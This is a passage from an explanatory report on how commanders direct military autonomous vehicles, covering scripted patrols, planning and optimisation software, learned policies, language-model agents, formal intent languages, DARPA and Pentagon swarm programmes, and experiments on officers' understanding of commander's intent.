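Each line is a "sequence", whose steps the program carries out in order until one fails. The whole list is a "fallback", in which the program tries each line until one applies. The program starts again from the top many times a second, so a low battery now interrupts the wait. The vehicle will also abandon a possible intruder to recharge, because the programmer put the battery first, perhaps without having an intruder in mind.

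Neither script would help if the depot caught fire. If the road is clear, nobody is within 30 metres and the battery is fine, every condition is false, so the vehicle drives past the burning roof to the next waypoint and films the fence, as it would on a quiet night. A human guard would raise the alarm even without instructions about fires.

A plan can end with a rule to stop and call the operator if anything else happens, but the rule works only for events the software can detect. A program that detects only people and obstacles won't register smoke. A time limit on each leg works better for some surprises. It would flag a vehicle stuck in mud, for example, even if nobody had programmed the software to recognise mud.

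### CERDEC's planning tools

*Commanders plan; autonomy facilitates* (Bailey, 2017) describes the Automated Planning Framework, a prototype CERDEC was building to guide a staff through the Army's planning procedure. According to Bailey, the procedure has seven steps, 44 tasks and hundreds of sub-tasks. Users could click on a step to get help with it, and the project's leader, Steve Mazza, compared the software to the tax program TurboTax. Staff members could log in from different places and work on the steps in any order. The software attached data on who, what, where and when to the symbols on their shared map, while the commander remained responsible for the "why".

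The framework could also compare courses of action in simulated war games and sound an alert under conditions specified in advance, such as enemy tanks appearing at a certain location. The alert follows an "if this, then that" rule, but its output goes to a person. That makes a missing rule less dangerous, since officers are presumably still watching the battle themselves. CERDEC hoped to move part of the framework into the Army's command-post software before a test in September 2018.

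The Energy Aware Mission Planning Tool was meant for people like the logistics officer who spent an hour on six fuel estimates. It would choose supply routes as well as calculate fuel use. The two jobs belong together because the shortest route may not use the least fuel. Suppose ten lorries can take a 60-kilometre road, on which each burns 0.5 litres per kilometre, or a 45-kilometre hill track, on which each burns 0.8. They would use 300 litres on the road and 360 on the track. If rain softened the track and raised consumption there to one litre per kilometre, they would use 450. An officer could do these sums by hand, but would have to redo them whenever the weather, the vehicles or the plan changed.

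According to the U.S. Army article, CERDEC expected later versions to recommend where to resupply and which vehicles to use. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers pushing operational energy data to tactical edge* reports that CERDEC's successor, the C5ISR Center, has since worked on sending energy data to soldiers in the field so they can predict shortages of fuel and battery power. This would help because the figures in any plan go out of date.

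*Energy-aware Mission Planning for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Fleets* (2023) gives software more of the planning. A human lists the places that a team of driverless vehicles has to visit, in no particular order. The planner starts from maps of the energy and time needed to cross the area, links every task to every other, and works out the routes, including meetings with a mobile charger. A computer is better suited to this work because even one vehicle can visit six places in 720 different orders. The planner is harder to place within CERDEC's levels, because under command by plan the human would normally decide the order as well as the tasks, and here the human only has to set the tasks.

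### Calling a play

Waypoints become a burden when there are many vehicles. An operator who gives twenty drones five waypoints each has to set a hundred map positions and keep the paths apart. With a "play" or "tactic", the operator names a group behaviour, such as surveying a building, and software chooses the vehicles and their paths. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a move the players have practised. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, explain that operators can specify as much of a play as they like, and automation fills in the rest within the play's limits.

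*A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (Beal, 2012) was an early proposal for human "officers" to command units of vehicles rather than individual ones. Beal, who worked at the research company Raytheon BBN, thought it unreasonable to expect vehicles to handle "take that hill" any time soon, but "spread out and advance 200 meters" required only changing the spacing and moving the group. Vehicles would carry out an order only as far as their own safety and supplies allowed, so a vehicle with bad orders might be useless but would not be in danger. Terrain can still prevent vehicles from following even a simple order, as when islands in Boston Harbor keep boats from forming a triangle.

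*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a working set of tactics. To order an overhead scan, for example, the operator draws a symbol on a map and can set the altitude, the number of aircraft and the distance between waypoints. A server breaks the tactic into simple commands, such as moving to a location, and the robots bid for them. The operator can also draw a line between tactics to run them in sequence, or a loop around particular robots to restrict the choice to those robots.

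In Raytheon BBN's system, a central program called the dispatcher chose the vehicles. It looked for nearby vehicles that were free and had the right equipment and enough battery. A commander could order a survey of a building in two clicks, and the dispatcher would find four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

If plays work perfectly, the operator's effort hardly grows with the size of the group, whereas under joystick control it grows with every robot. Leaving a swarm alone can even help, because it may need time to settle after a command, and a new command sent too soon disrupts it. Walker and colleagues call this "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula instead assumes that a robot's performance declines while its operator is attending to something else.

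### The OFFSET trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested plays on a large scale in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which began in 2017 and held its final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The programme aimed to support small infantry units with swarms of up to 250 aircraft and ground robots across eight city blocks. Raytheon BBN led one team and Northrop Grumman the other. In mock towns, printed tags stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and high-value targets. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth if it came too close.

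The Raytheon BBN team's commander used an interface called I3, which showed the town in a virtual-reality headset as a model on a table. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander triggered its phases one by one. Most missions began with waves of drones surveying the buildings. Scripts handled some setbacks. A neutralised ground robot drove to a "medic" if the swarm had located one, and a neutralised drone flew back and landed.

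Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their title with "Yes!" How many vehicles one person really commanded depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| The team's whole fleet of real vehicles | 183 |
| The most vehicles under the operator's control, real and simulated | 226 |
| Real vehicles ready for the visitors' day, 16 November | 91 |
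| Different real vehicles deployed in the first 35 minutes that day | 74 |
| Different vehicles deployed later that day, real and simulated | 103 |

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) gives the fleet figure, and the 226 comes from Walker and colleagues. CCAST is the name of the Raytheon BBN team. Probably far fewer vehicles were working at any one moment than were deployed, since a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and hazards neutralised many vehicles early on.

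A single commander entered the commands for the swarm but did not run it alone. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher, and a team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were above the threshold for overload. The paper reports 3.19 per cent, apparently because Adams and colleagues divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system, so an ordinary soldier might have found it harder.

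The headset also had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. They used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft instead. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. The estimates may understate workload at the worst moments, because an average does not rise in a crisis. However, stress probably raised some estimates, because it increases heart rate. The 3.1 per cent figure is best treated as a rough indication that the commanders were not overloaded most of the time.

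The timing of the overload is more informative than the total. On the visitors' day, vehicles got in each other's way as they left the launch area. A commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to resolve this on their own, but with visitors watching, this one intervened early, and the workload estimates rose sharply. During the first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent afterwards.

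The longest spell of overload in any shift came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The swarm was barely operating at the time because the mobile network connecting the vehicles kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue tactics to 30 simulated vehicles instead. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that overload most often occurred when commanders had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available, and that the number of robots may matter less than people had thought. Her point about numbers seems right when software assigns the vehicles, but only while the software can be trusted to assign them.

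Later the same day, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, some older drones began falling out of the sky soon after launch. The commander was getting no position data and had to fix the connection before ordering the rest home. Other vehicles broke down without the dispatcher detecting it. Commanders could guess which were faulty from the vehicles' earlier behavior, so they started choosing vehicles by hand. They also had to choose by hand when the dispatcher mixed real drones with simulated ones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. One commander described feeling "red lined" by this work.

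Walker and colleagues report that late in missions the commander often ended up directing vehicles individually, sometimes one waypoint at a time. They had built the high-level interface first, and concluded that it would probably have been better to start with the low-level controls. Their experience also counts against the common claim that swarms are robust because they can lose members and keep working, since a failed drone still took up the commander's attention even though the swarm could do without it.

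The Northrop Grumman team had similar trouble at first. In a 2020 exercise it had up to 80 robots available, but radio problems limited how many it could use at once. Williamson and colleagues report that by the final exercise the team normally ran 40 aircraft and 20 ground robots, and that the communication problems returned in stress tests with close to 100 vehicles. These runs normally had two operators, one in a tower and one on the ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) set a more ambitious target of one operator commanding more than 150 vehicles in the same exercise.

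### Testing a plan in advance

Command by plan is easier to test than software that sets its own tasks, because the tester knows what the machine is supposed to do. The depot's state-machine script has three states and seven kinds of event, which makes 21 combinations, and it has rules for eight of them. Most of the 13 gaps are harmless, but anyone who goes through them will find the battery problem within minutes, and will also see that a returning vehicle does not report people it meets. A route planner is just as easy to check on a small map where the right answer is known.

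The fire is not among the 21 combinations, so the tester would miss it for the same reason as the programmer. Simulation has the same weakness. The Raytheon BBN team rehearsed its mission plans on simulated vehicles, which never blocked each other and always carried out their tactics. A plan could pass every rehearsal and still leave real vehicles blocking each other at the launch area. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that problems they met in the field often appeared less serious in simulation.

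Predictability can also help the enemy. If the patrol passes the same four waypoints at the same times every night, someone watching the depot will soon learn when the northern fence is unguarded. The operator can vary the times and the order, but then has to keep writing new plans or let software choose between them.

Command by plan works best for supply runs and surveys, because the tasks are known in advance and a vehicle whose software can't handle a situation can usually stop without doing much harm. It works less well in combat, where the plan may be wrong before the vehicles arrive. Czerwinski made the same criticism of planning for human forces. Software still has this problem, although it can make a new plan quickly.

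A faster planner still needs to be given the purpose of the plan. When two commanders shared the Raytheon BBN swarm in the final exercise, each could see the tactics the other had issued but had to guess their purpose, because a tactic does not record its goal. The software has even less information. If four of the five drones surveying a building fail, it can report that the tactic has failed, but it cannot infer that the commander only wanted to know whether the front door was open, which the fifth drone could have checked.

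## Command by intent: software works out how to reach an objective

Under command by intent, the commander who wanted to know whether the front door was open could ask the software. It would decide how many drones to send and where they should look, so one working drone might be enough.

CERDEC's example was an order to patrol and secure an area. A human guard could start on this at once, but software can't, because no sensor measures "secure". Somebody first has to turn the word into conditions a program can check.

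### Turning "secure" into something a program can check

For the supply depot, the staff might decide that "secure" means three things: a camera has seen every part of the fence in the last 20 minutes, both gates are shut, and no unidentified person is within 100 metres. The program can check the first condition with the vehicles' position logs, the second with a sensor on each gate and the third, less reliably, with software that detects people in video. Unlike reaching a waypoint, which a vehicle does once, these conditions have to stay true all night, so a vehicle must film each stretch of fence again within 20 minutes of the last pass.

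This definition determines much of the mission. If the fence is 2,400 metres long and a vehicle patrols at two metres per second, one lap takes 20 minutes. A single vehicle would only just meet the first condition, and would break it if it stopped at all. The software can therefore work out that it needs both ground vehicles, on opposite sides of the depot, although nobody ordered two patrols. If the staff had specified 40 minutes, one vehicle would have been enough.

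The program also needs a list of the actions it may take, such as driving to a place, filming, shutting a gate and sounding an alarm. A human guard who finds a broken lock might wedge the gate shut with a plank, but the program can do this only if someone has put wedging gates on the list and fitted a vehicle with an arm.

The staff then set limits, which might keep the vehicles out of a nearby village and require them to hold 20 per cent of their battery in reserve. CERDEC wrote in the U.S. Army's *mission command on semi automatic* that commanders would trust the technology only if people set the parameters within which it could operate.

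The program then searches for a combination of actions that meets the conditions without breaking a limit, and sends the first actions to the vehicles. While they work, it compares their reports with the plan. If a vehicle should have reached the eastern gate by 22:10 but is still stuck in mud at 22:15, the program searches again from the current situation and can change the tasks as well as the path.

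Replanning can cause trouble when two plans are almost equally good. Small changes in an estimate can make the software switch repeatedly between them, so the vehicles keep turning around. Programmers commonly prevent this by requiring a new plan to beat the current one by some margin.

Symbolic planning, optimisation, learned policies and language-model agents can all do the searching. They differ mainly in what people have to supply beforehand.

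### Symbolic planning

A symbolic planner describes the world as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the program can use it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute introduced this format in 1971 with a planner called STRIPS, and many planners still use formats derived from it.

Suppose the goal is to film the north and south sides of the depot. The drone's battery is flat, and the generator is off but has fuel. One ground vehicle is available. The track to the north is flooded and the track to the south is dry. The planner has four actions:

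| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Start the generator | The generator has fuel | The generator is running |
| Charge the drone | The generator is running | The drone is charged |
| Film a side by drone | The drone is charged | The camera has filmed that side; the drone is no longer charged |
| Film a side by vehicle | The vehicle works and the track to that side is dry | The camera has filmed that side |

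The planner can work backwards from the goal. To film the north side, the vehicle would need a dry track, and no action on the list dries a track. The drone would need a charge, which requires a running generator and therefore fuel, which is available. For the south side, the vehicle can leave at once, while the drone would have to charge again. The shortest plan therefore has four actions: start the generator, charge the drone, film the north side by drone and film the south side by vehicle.

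The software started the generator without being told to. In the scripted patrol, by contrast, a vehicle waited until its battery went flat because the script lacked one rule about the battery.

Suppose the vehicle breaks down after the drone has filmed the north side. The planner removes the fact that the vehicle works and searches again. The generator is still running, so the new plan is to charge the drone and film the south side with it. If the generator had run out of fuel too, the planner would have tried every option and could have reported that no plan exists. The operator would then know that the goal needs another machine or another action.

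The planner can account only for the effects it has been given. The generator may be loud enough to give away the depot's position, but the table does not list noise, so the planner treats starting the generator as harmless. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions, so planners have to use estimates of the remaining distance to the goal to avoid examining most of them. The basic version also assumes that every action works as described, which is less likely on a battlefield than in a warehouse.

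### Optimising a score

Often several plans achieve the goal to different degrees, and someone has to decide how much of one benefit to give up for another. An optimiser scores each plan and chooses the highest-scoring one that stays within the limits.

Suppose the commander wants two ground vehicles to watch as much of the surrounding land as possible, but would also like them back. The staff write the score as:

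score = hectares covered − weight × expected number of vehicles lost

The weight is the number of hectares the staff would leave unwatched to avoid losing one vehicle. A wide loop runs through woods where the enemy may have laid mines. The staff put the chance of losing each vehicle there at 15 per cent, so the expected loss for two vehicles is 2 × 0.15, or 0.3 vehicles. They put the chance at 2.5 per cent on a close loop along the fence, which gives an expected loss of 0.05 vehicles.

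| Plan | Hectares covered | Expected vehicles lost | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide loop | 90 | 0.30 | 60 | 30 |
| Close loop | 60 | 0.05 | 55 | 50 |

When the weight on vehicle losses is 100, the software sends the vehicles on a wide loop through the woods. At 200, it keeps them by the fence. The wide loop covers 30 more hectares but loses another 0.25 vehicles, so the two plans score equally at a weight of 30 ÷ 0.25, or 120. The land, the vehicles and the enemy are the same in both cases, so the person who set the weight determined the route, perhaps without looking at a map.

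Limits can have the same effect. Suppose the weight stays at 200 and a staff officer adds a rule that the patrol must cover at least 75 hectares. The rule excludes the close loop, so the software sends the vehicles through the woods, although that plan scores only 30. The choice of objective can matter even more. If the score counted only the ground within 300 metres of the fence, and both loops covered all of it, the close loop would score higher at any weight above zero.

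The software also takes the risk estimates as given. If the true chance of losing a vehicle in the woods is 20 per cent, the wide loop's expected loss is 0.4 and its score at weight 100 is 50, below the close loop's 55. An optimiser using the old estimate would still choose the wide loop.

Few commanders could say how many hectares a vehicle is worth, so the staff can ask them to choose between sample plans instead. In this example, a commander who prefers the close loop has a weight above 120, and a few more choices would narrow it down. Alternatively, the software can leave out the weight and show every plan that no other plan beats on both coverage and risk. That list would include both loops, and the commander would choose from it directly.

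Planning software could test many courses of action in a simulator, but it needs a definition of success to score them, and programming the commander's intent by hand takes valuable time. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the score from the commander's own words. Their tool analyses the language of a freely written intent and shows the commander its interpretation as a "back brief", the military term for repeating an order to check one's understanding. It then produces a measure for comparing courses of action.

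Platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and liked being able to check it. Their reaction is better evidence for the back brief than for the score, because a commander can recognise his own intent in a picture without being able to tell whether the formula behind it ranks plans sensibly. Schadd and colleagues present the measure as a first step towards connecting intent with machine learning.

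### Learned policies

A policy is a rule that connects what a machine observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, a program develops the policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, and receives a reward for good results. The programmers write the reward, which involves setting a weight, as in the optimisation example.

Suppose a program has no information about the risk in the woods and repeatedly sends two simulated vehicles round the wide loop. With the weight at 100, a run scores 90 if both vehicles return, −10 if one does and −110 if neither does. After each run, the program moves its estimate of the loop's value a tenth of the way towards the result. If the estimate is 50, a run that scores 90 raises it to 54. If the next run scores −10, the estimate falls to 47.6. As long as the program gradually takes smaller steps, the estimate settles over thousands of runs near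 60, the score the optimiser calculated directly from the staff's estimates.

A real policy makes many smaller choices, such as whether to slow down at a bend, and typically uses a neural network to assess new situations. The trained policy can react in a fraction of a second without searching for a plan. It may also find tactics that no programmer thought of, such as waiting behind a wall until a drone has checked the road.

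But the program learns only about the simulated woods. If the simulated enemy never hides in a drainage pipe, the policy won't learn to avoid pipes. The weight is also harder to change than in an optimiser, where a staff officer can edit one number and get a new plan the same evening. A policy trained at a weight of 100 will keep behaving as if a vehicle were worth 100 hectares until someone retrains it, unless its designers made the weight one of its inputs.

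In the 2017 talk that the U.S. Army reported, Stuart Young argued that robots should keep learning in the field, remembering how their decisions about an unfamiliar obstacle turned out and doing better the next time. He asked only that a robot's actions be reasonable and within the commander's intent, not that its decisions be perfect, since soldiers make mistakes too. That standard is sensible for a subordinate but hard to write as a reward. A robot that keeps learning may also behave differently a week after the staff approved it.

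### Language-model agents

A language model can start from an order in ordinary words, but it needs other software to act on it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes this software as memory, tools and a loop that runs the model repeatedly, which together with the model make an agent. Under the paper's definition, a system shows agency when it pursues assigned goals without explicit procedural instructions, acts without a human in between and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. This is close to CERDEC's description of command by intent, although the paper treats agency as a matter of degree.

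The model uses a tool by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that ordinary software can carry out. Suppose the commander types an order to keep the depot secure until six in the morning and stay away from the village. An agent might proceed as follows:

1. The model divides the order into tasks, such as watching the fence and checking the gates.
2. It requests the outlines of the depot and the village from a map program.
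3. It sends a route planner the places to visit and a 500-metre zone around the village to avoid.
4. It compares the routes that come back and tells another program which vehicle should take which.
5. When a vehicle reports a flooded track, the loop adds the report to the model's input, and the model requests a new route.

The model chose the figure of 500 metres, which the commander never mentioned, and the whole patrol depends on it. An optimiser would have required a person to enter a distance, which is inconvenient but makes somebody think about it. An agent can fill such gaps without alerting anyone, so its users need to see the values it has chosen as well as the finished route.

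In this example, a conventional planner still finds the path. The language model can also write the goal for a symbolic planner or suggest weights for an optimiser, and the planner or optimiser can then reject any plan that breaks a limit. This seems safer than letting the model write the whole plan, because it can produce a fluent plan that uses a bridge the map lists as destroyed.

Richard and colleagues point out that each output becomes the next input, so mistakes can also build up. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time. Checks between steps can raise that figure, but they have to catch the error before a vehicle acts on it.

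### Formal languages for intent

Two officers, or two programs, can interpret the same sentence differently. A battle management language reduces this problem by dividing an order into fixed fields for who, what, where, when and why, with a grammar for combining them. Its developers wanted computers to process orders automatically, but also wanted the language to be expressive enough to state a commander's goals.

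The same fields can hold quite different kinds of order:

| Field | An order to a vehicle that follows a plan | An order to a system that plans for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Vehicle 2 | The patrol group |
| What | Drive and film | Secure |
| Where | Waypoints 1 to 4 | The depot and its surroundings |
| When | Start at 22:00 | From 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Why | To record the state of the fence | So that a convoy can refuel at dawn |

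A machine that cannot plan needs an order broken down into actions it can carry out directly, while a more capable one can start from a task such as "secure". The "why" field contains most of the intent and is the hardest to use. Any program can store the words "so that a convoy can refuel at dawn", but to act on them it needs the information that a convoy requires an open gate and a working fuel pump, and that a blocked gate matters more at half past five than at midnight.

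The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization adopted a Coalition Battle Management Language in 2014 and then developed a successor called C2SIM. Both are meant to let allied countries' command systems and simulations exchange orders and reports. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* describes how NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence developed a C2SIM extension for autonomous systems as part of a robotics project. A common format lets a robot receive an order, but the robot still needs a planner to act on it.

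George Mason University's project *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control* studies how software can reason about a commander's intent. It expresses the intent as an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A computer then processes the intent with logic and with Allen's interval algebra, which defines 13 ways in which two periods of time can relate. If the intent requires a drone to watch a road for as long as a convoy is on it, the convoy's time on the road must fall within the drone's time watching it. A program can then reject a plan in which the drone leaves five minutes before the convoy does.

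An order must also fit the rules that apply to it and the powers of whoever receives it. In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, McDermott and Folds proposed a language to cover all of these, called RECITAL (Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent and Transfer of Authority Language). Rules of engagement are a force's standing limits on what it may do, and a transfer of authority gives someone or something the right to decide. McDermott and Folds argue that these rules and transfers are almost always communicated separately from the intent, and that this is a common cause of failures.

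They explain the idea with the navigation app Waze. A driver states an intent by choosing the fastest or the shortest route. Pressing "start" transfers authority over the route to the app. If there is an accident ahead, the app offers the decision back to the driver, who can accept a new route or first look at the accident's location and other drivers' comments. The choice between fastest and shortest works like the weight in the patrol example, since it can change the whole route without the driver naming any roads.

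One military example is an invented mission to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz within 24 hours. The rules of engagement forbid drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. But the ship's drone has to fly at 2,000 feet or lower to detect mines, and one corner of the search area is about nine and a half nautical miles from the Iranian island of Qeshm, so the drone can't follow both the intent and the rule there. Software given only the intent would search that corner anyway, while treating the rule as a limit would leave a gap in the search. Somebody needs the authority to choose, and the software must be able to identify that person.

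In another part of the scenario, a different drone finds a suspected mine close to a zone it must not enter. Neither the drone's map nor the operator's is precise enough to show whether the mine is inside the zone, but a more accurate satellite source places it inside. With RECITAL, the operator would receive an alert and the drone would hand back control for that part of the mission. The operator could thus control the drone more closely for a few minutes and then return to command by intent. McDermott and Folds illustrated this with a prototype interface and a simple simulation, not a real drone.

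They thought it impractical to give automated systems orders in unstructured text, because this would require language processing far beyond what was available. Their article came out in November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that obstacle has since become much smaller. Their other reason for a formal language was that machines lack the sense of context, history and unspoken contingencies that trained people share, and this reason has held up better.

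Plain speech and formal languages can also work together. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Army Research to Transform Soldier-Robot Communication* describes Army Research Laboratory software that reduces different phrasings of an instruction to an underlying meaning a robot can act on. A soldier could then speak normally while the robot received a consistent order. The software is less useful when commanders mean different things by the same phrase, as they easily could with "secure".

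Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, call for a common standard across the American forces. According to Smith's summary for the trade site ExecutiveBiz, they propose a universal layer for messages and tasks, modelled on the USB standard for connecting electronic devices. This would make it easier to give one order to machines from several manufacturers. But USB transfers a file without defining what its contents mean, and the proposed layer would also need shared definitions of tasks and objectives.

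### What the programmes of 2025 and 2026 have shown

Yamada and Schaefer cite Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, as an example of useful autonomy. In their account, operators tasked and launched the drones, and software handled navigation, timing and keeping the drones out of each other's way. President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones were used, with a corresponding number of operators, so the software does not seem to have greatly reduced the number of pilots needed. People had also chosen the targets. By CERDEC's definitions this was at most command by plan. It was, however, a real attack, while most of the other examples are tests or announcements.

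The Pentagon is trying to go further with the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a $100 million contest that began in January 2026. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, from writing software to real-world tests. The software has to turn spoken commands into digital instructions and coordinate drones in the air and at sea. Later phases add finding targets and, eventually, attacking them.

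One of the successful entries would use separate software to interpret the commander's words and to decide how the drones respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), Applied Intuition would supply the operator's interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and software from Noda AI would control the drones. An open-source OpenAI model would translate the commander's speech into instructions, but people familiar with the bid said the model would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

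Defence officials told Bloomberg that they want to limit generative AI to translation in this way, The Decoder reports. This works well for specific orders such as "Send four drones to the north fence", which leave little to interpret. But translating "keep the depot secure" into instructions for drones requires deciding what the drones should do. If the language model makes that decision, it is planning as well as translating. The model stays within the officials' limit if it passes on the objective and Noda AI's software makes the decision. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on how vague an order the system accepts, and a commander under pressure will probably give vaguer orders.

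Companies have accepted different roles. The Decoder reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were working together on the entire project. *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (Richman, 2026) reports that Google had won a place in the next stage but withdrew after an internal audit.

In November 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that the Orchestrator programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats the department's claim that the software lets one operator direct different kinds of unmanned vehicle together. The contest evaluated software for tasking, managing and understanding machines from different makers. If it works as the department claims, the software decides at least how to coordinate the vehicles. That alone would not make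 it command by intent, because the dispatcher in DARPA's OFFSET trials also assigned a mixed group of vehicles to tasks a human had chosen. The claim would be easier to assess with a list of the operator's orders and a count of how often the operator had to take over.

TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* is sceptical for a related reason. Drone light shows look like swarms but follow programmed routes under central control. Drones in a military swarm would have to share information, adapt to losses and divide up decisions while an enemy jammed them. The article considers this largely unproven in combat, and also questions whether speaking to drones will save time or just add another layer between the commander and the machines.

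Planning aids could use command by intent with less immediate risk, because displaying a bad plan does not move any forces. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues say it will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. The announcement describes the purpose of Agent Network. Schadd's group showed Dutch platoon commanders a more modest tool based on the same idea, and that tool is better documented.

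With such a system, the commander would still choose the option, but the software would decide which reports matter and which courses of action are worth developing. CERDEC's Automated Planning Framework guided staff officers through this work, whereas an agent that drafts the options would do part of it for them. A busy commander may examine the plans on the screen carefully without considering any that the software left out.

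US Army aviation wants drones that take orders so that their operators don't have to fly them. The blog post *AI Drones That Understand Commander's Intent* attributes this aim to Major General Clair Gill, whom it calls the Army's top aviator, and says he wants software that lets a drone accept an order and carry it out with "disciplined algorithms". The post connects this aim with staffing. It refers to a four-soldier team for a drone, and a platoon would soon run out of people if every additional aircraft needed more operators.

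The Army Applications Laboratory's *Use Cases Advanced Autonomy* raises the question of how autonomous systems could act on a commander's vision and intent instead of just carrying out directed tasks. This account of the ambition is secondhand, and which decisions software would make is still undecided. The paper also notes that most robotic equipment still needs several operators. Command by plan already frees operators from piloting, so the Army could solve much of this staffing problem without command by intent.

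## How intent is misunderstood, and how that is tested

An order that leaves the method open works only if the recipient understands the purpose as the commander meant it. Researchers tested this on US Army officers in the 1990s, before anyone could test it on software. The officers did what their commander wanted in about half the cases, or a third by a stricter count.

### Sixteen company commanders and a broken plan

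*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an experiment with four battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from brigade and wrote his own, with a statement of intent. Before the test began, the four company commanders under him then wrote their orders and briefed them back to him, which is the Army's usual check on understanding.

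An investigator read the orders and invented two events for each battalion. In the first, something stopped a company from completing its specific mission but not from achieving the battalion commander's larger objective. In the second, the company succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The plan covered neither event, but Shattuck and Woods considered the intent statements sufficient to work out a response. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his intent.

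Sixteen officers each responded to two events, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53 per cent). Shattuck and Woods thought six of the 17 were weak. In three, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted the information he had. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 responses matched (34 per cent). *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) gives 52 and 32 per cent for the same experiment, but the counts support the original figures.

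The stricter count of 11 matches may be too strict. The three lucky responses clearly don't show understanding, but the other three are harder to dismiss, because an intent statement is supposed to allow more than one action and the commander whose intent it was accepted them. Including them gives 14 matches, or 44 per cent. There were also only 32 responses. Even if they were independent, 11 matches would be consistent with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent. They were not fully independent, since each battalion commander's order affected eight of them.

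Some of the mismatches had little to do with intent. One officer chose a manoeuvre he had no time to complete, and others didn't use information they had about the enemy. A few would not act until they knew more. The clearest failures to use the intent came from officers who stuck to their assigned mission while a major event nearby endangered the larger objective. Unsuccessful officers generally didn't mention the intent statement. Successful ones first established where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the statement and said they would have to coordinate with their neighbours.

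According to Holder, the length of time two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay". Keithly and Ferris argue that people who trust each other learn to anticipate each other's actions. Holder's results are some evidence against this, but an experiment with four battalions can't refute it.

### Stating priorities instead of a path

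The wording of the statements may explain some of the failures. Holder reports that Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements in 1993 and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. They often did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure.

Doctrine asked commanders to focus on what their subordinates had to accomplish. Shattuck and Woods explain that, in practice, commanders also learned to include a method. In the experiment, the method was often very specific, amounting to a path from the starting position to the end state. Describing that path in more detail doesn't help a subordinate who meets an unexpected obstacle on it.

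An order to bring fuel to the depot over the northern bridge by five o'clock is useless once the bridge is down. If the commander had written that the fuel must arrive before dawn, and that losing a lorry is better than arriving late, the driver could decide to risk a ford.

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested this difference in a simulated law-enforcement task. Participants ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers compared each ranking with the leader's by calculating a rank correlation. One common version is:

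correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of actions. Suppose there are four, and a subordinate ranks them as the leader does but swaps the first two. Two actions are each one place out, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

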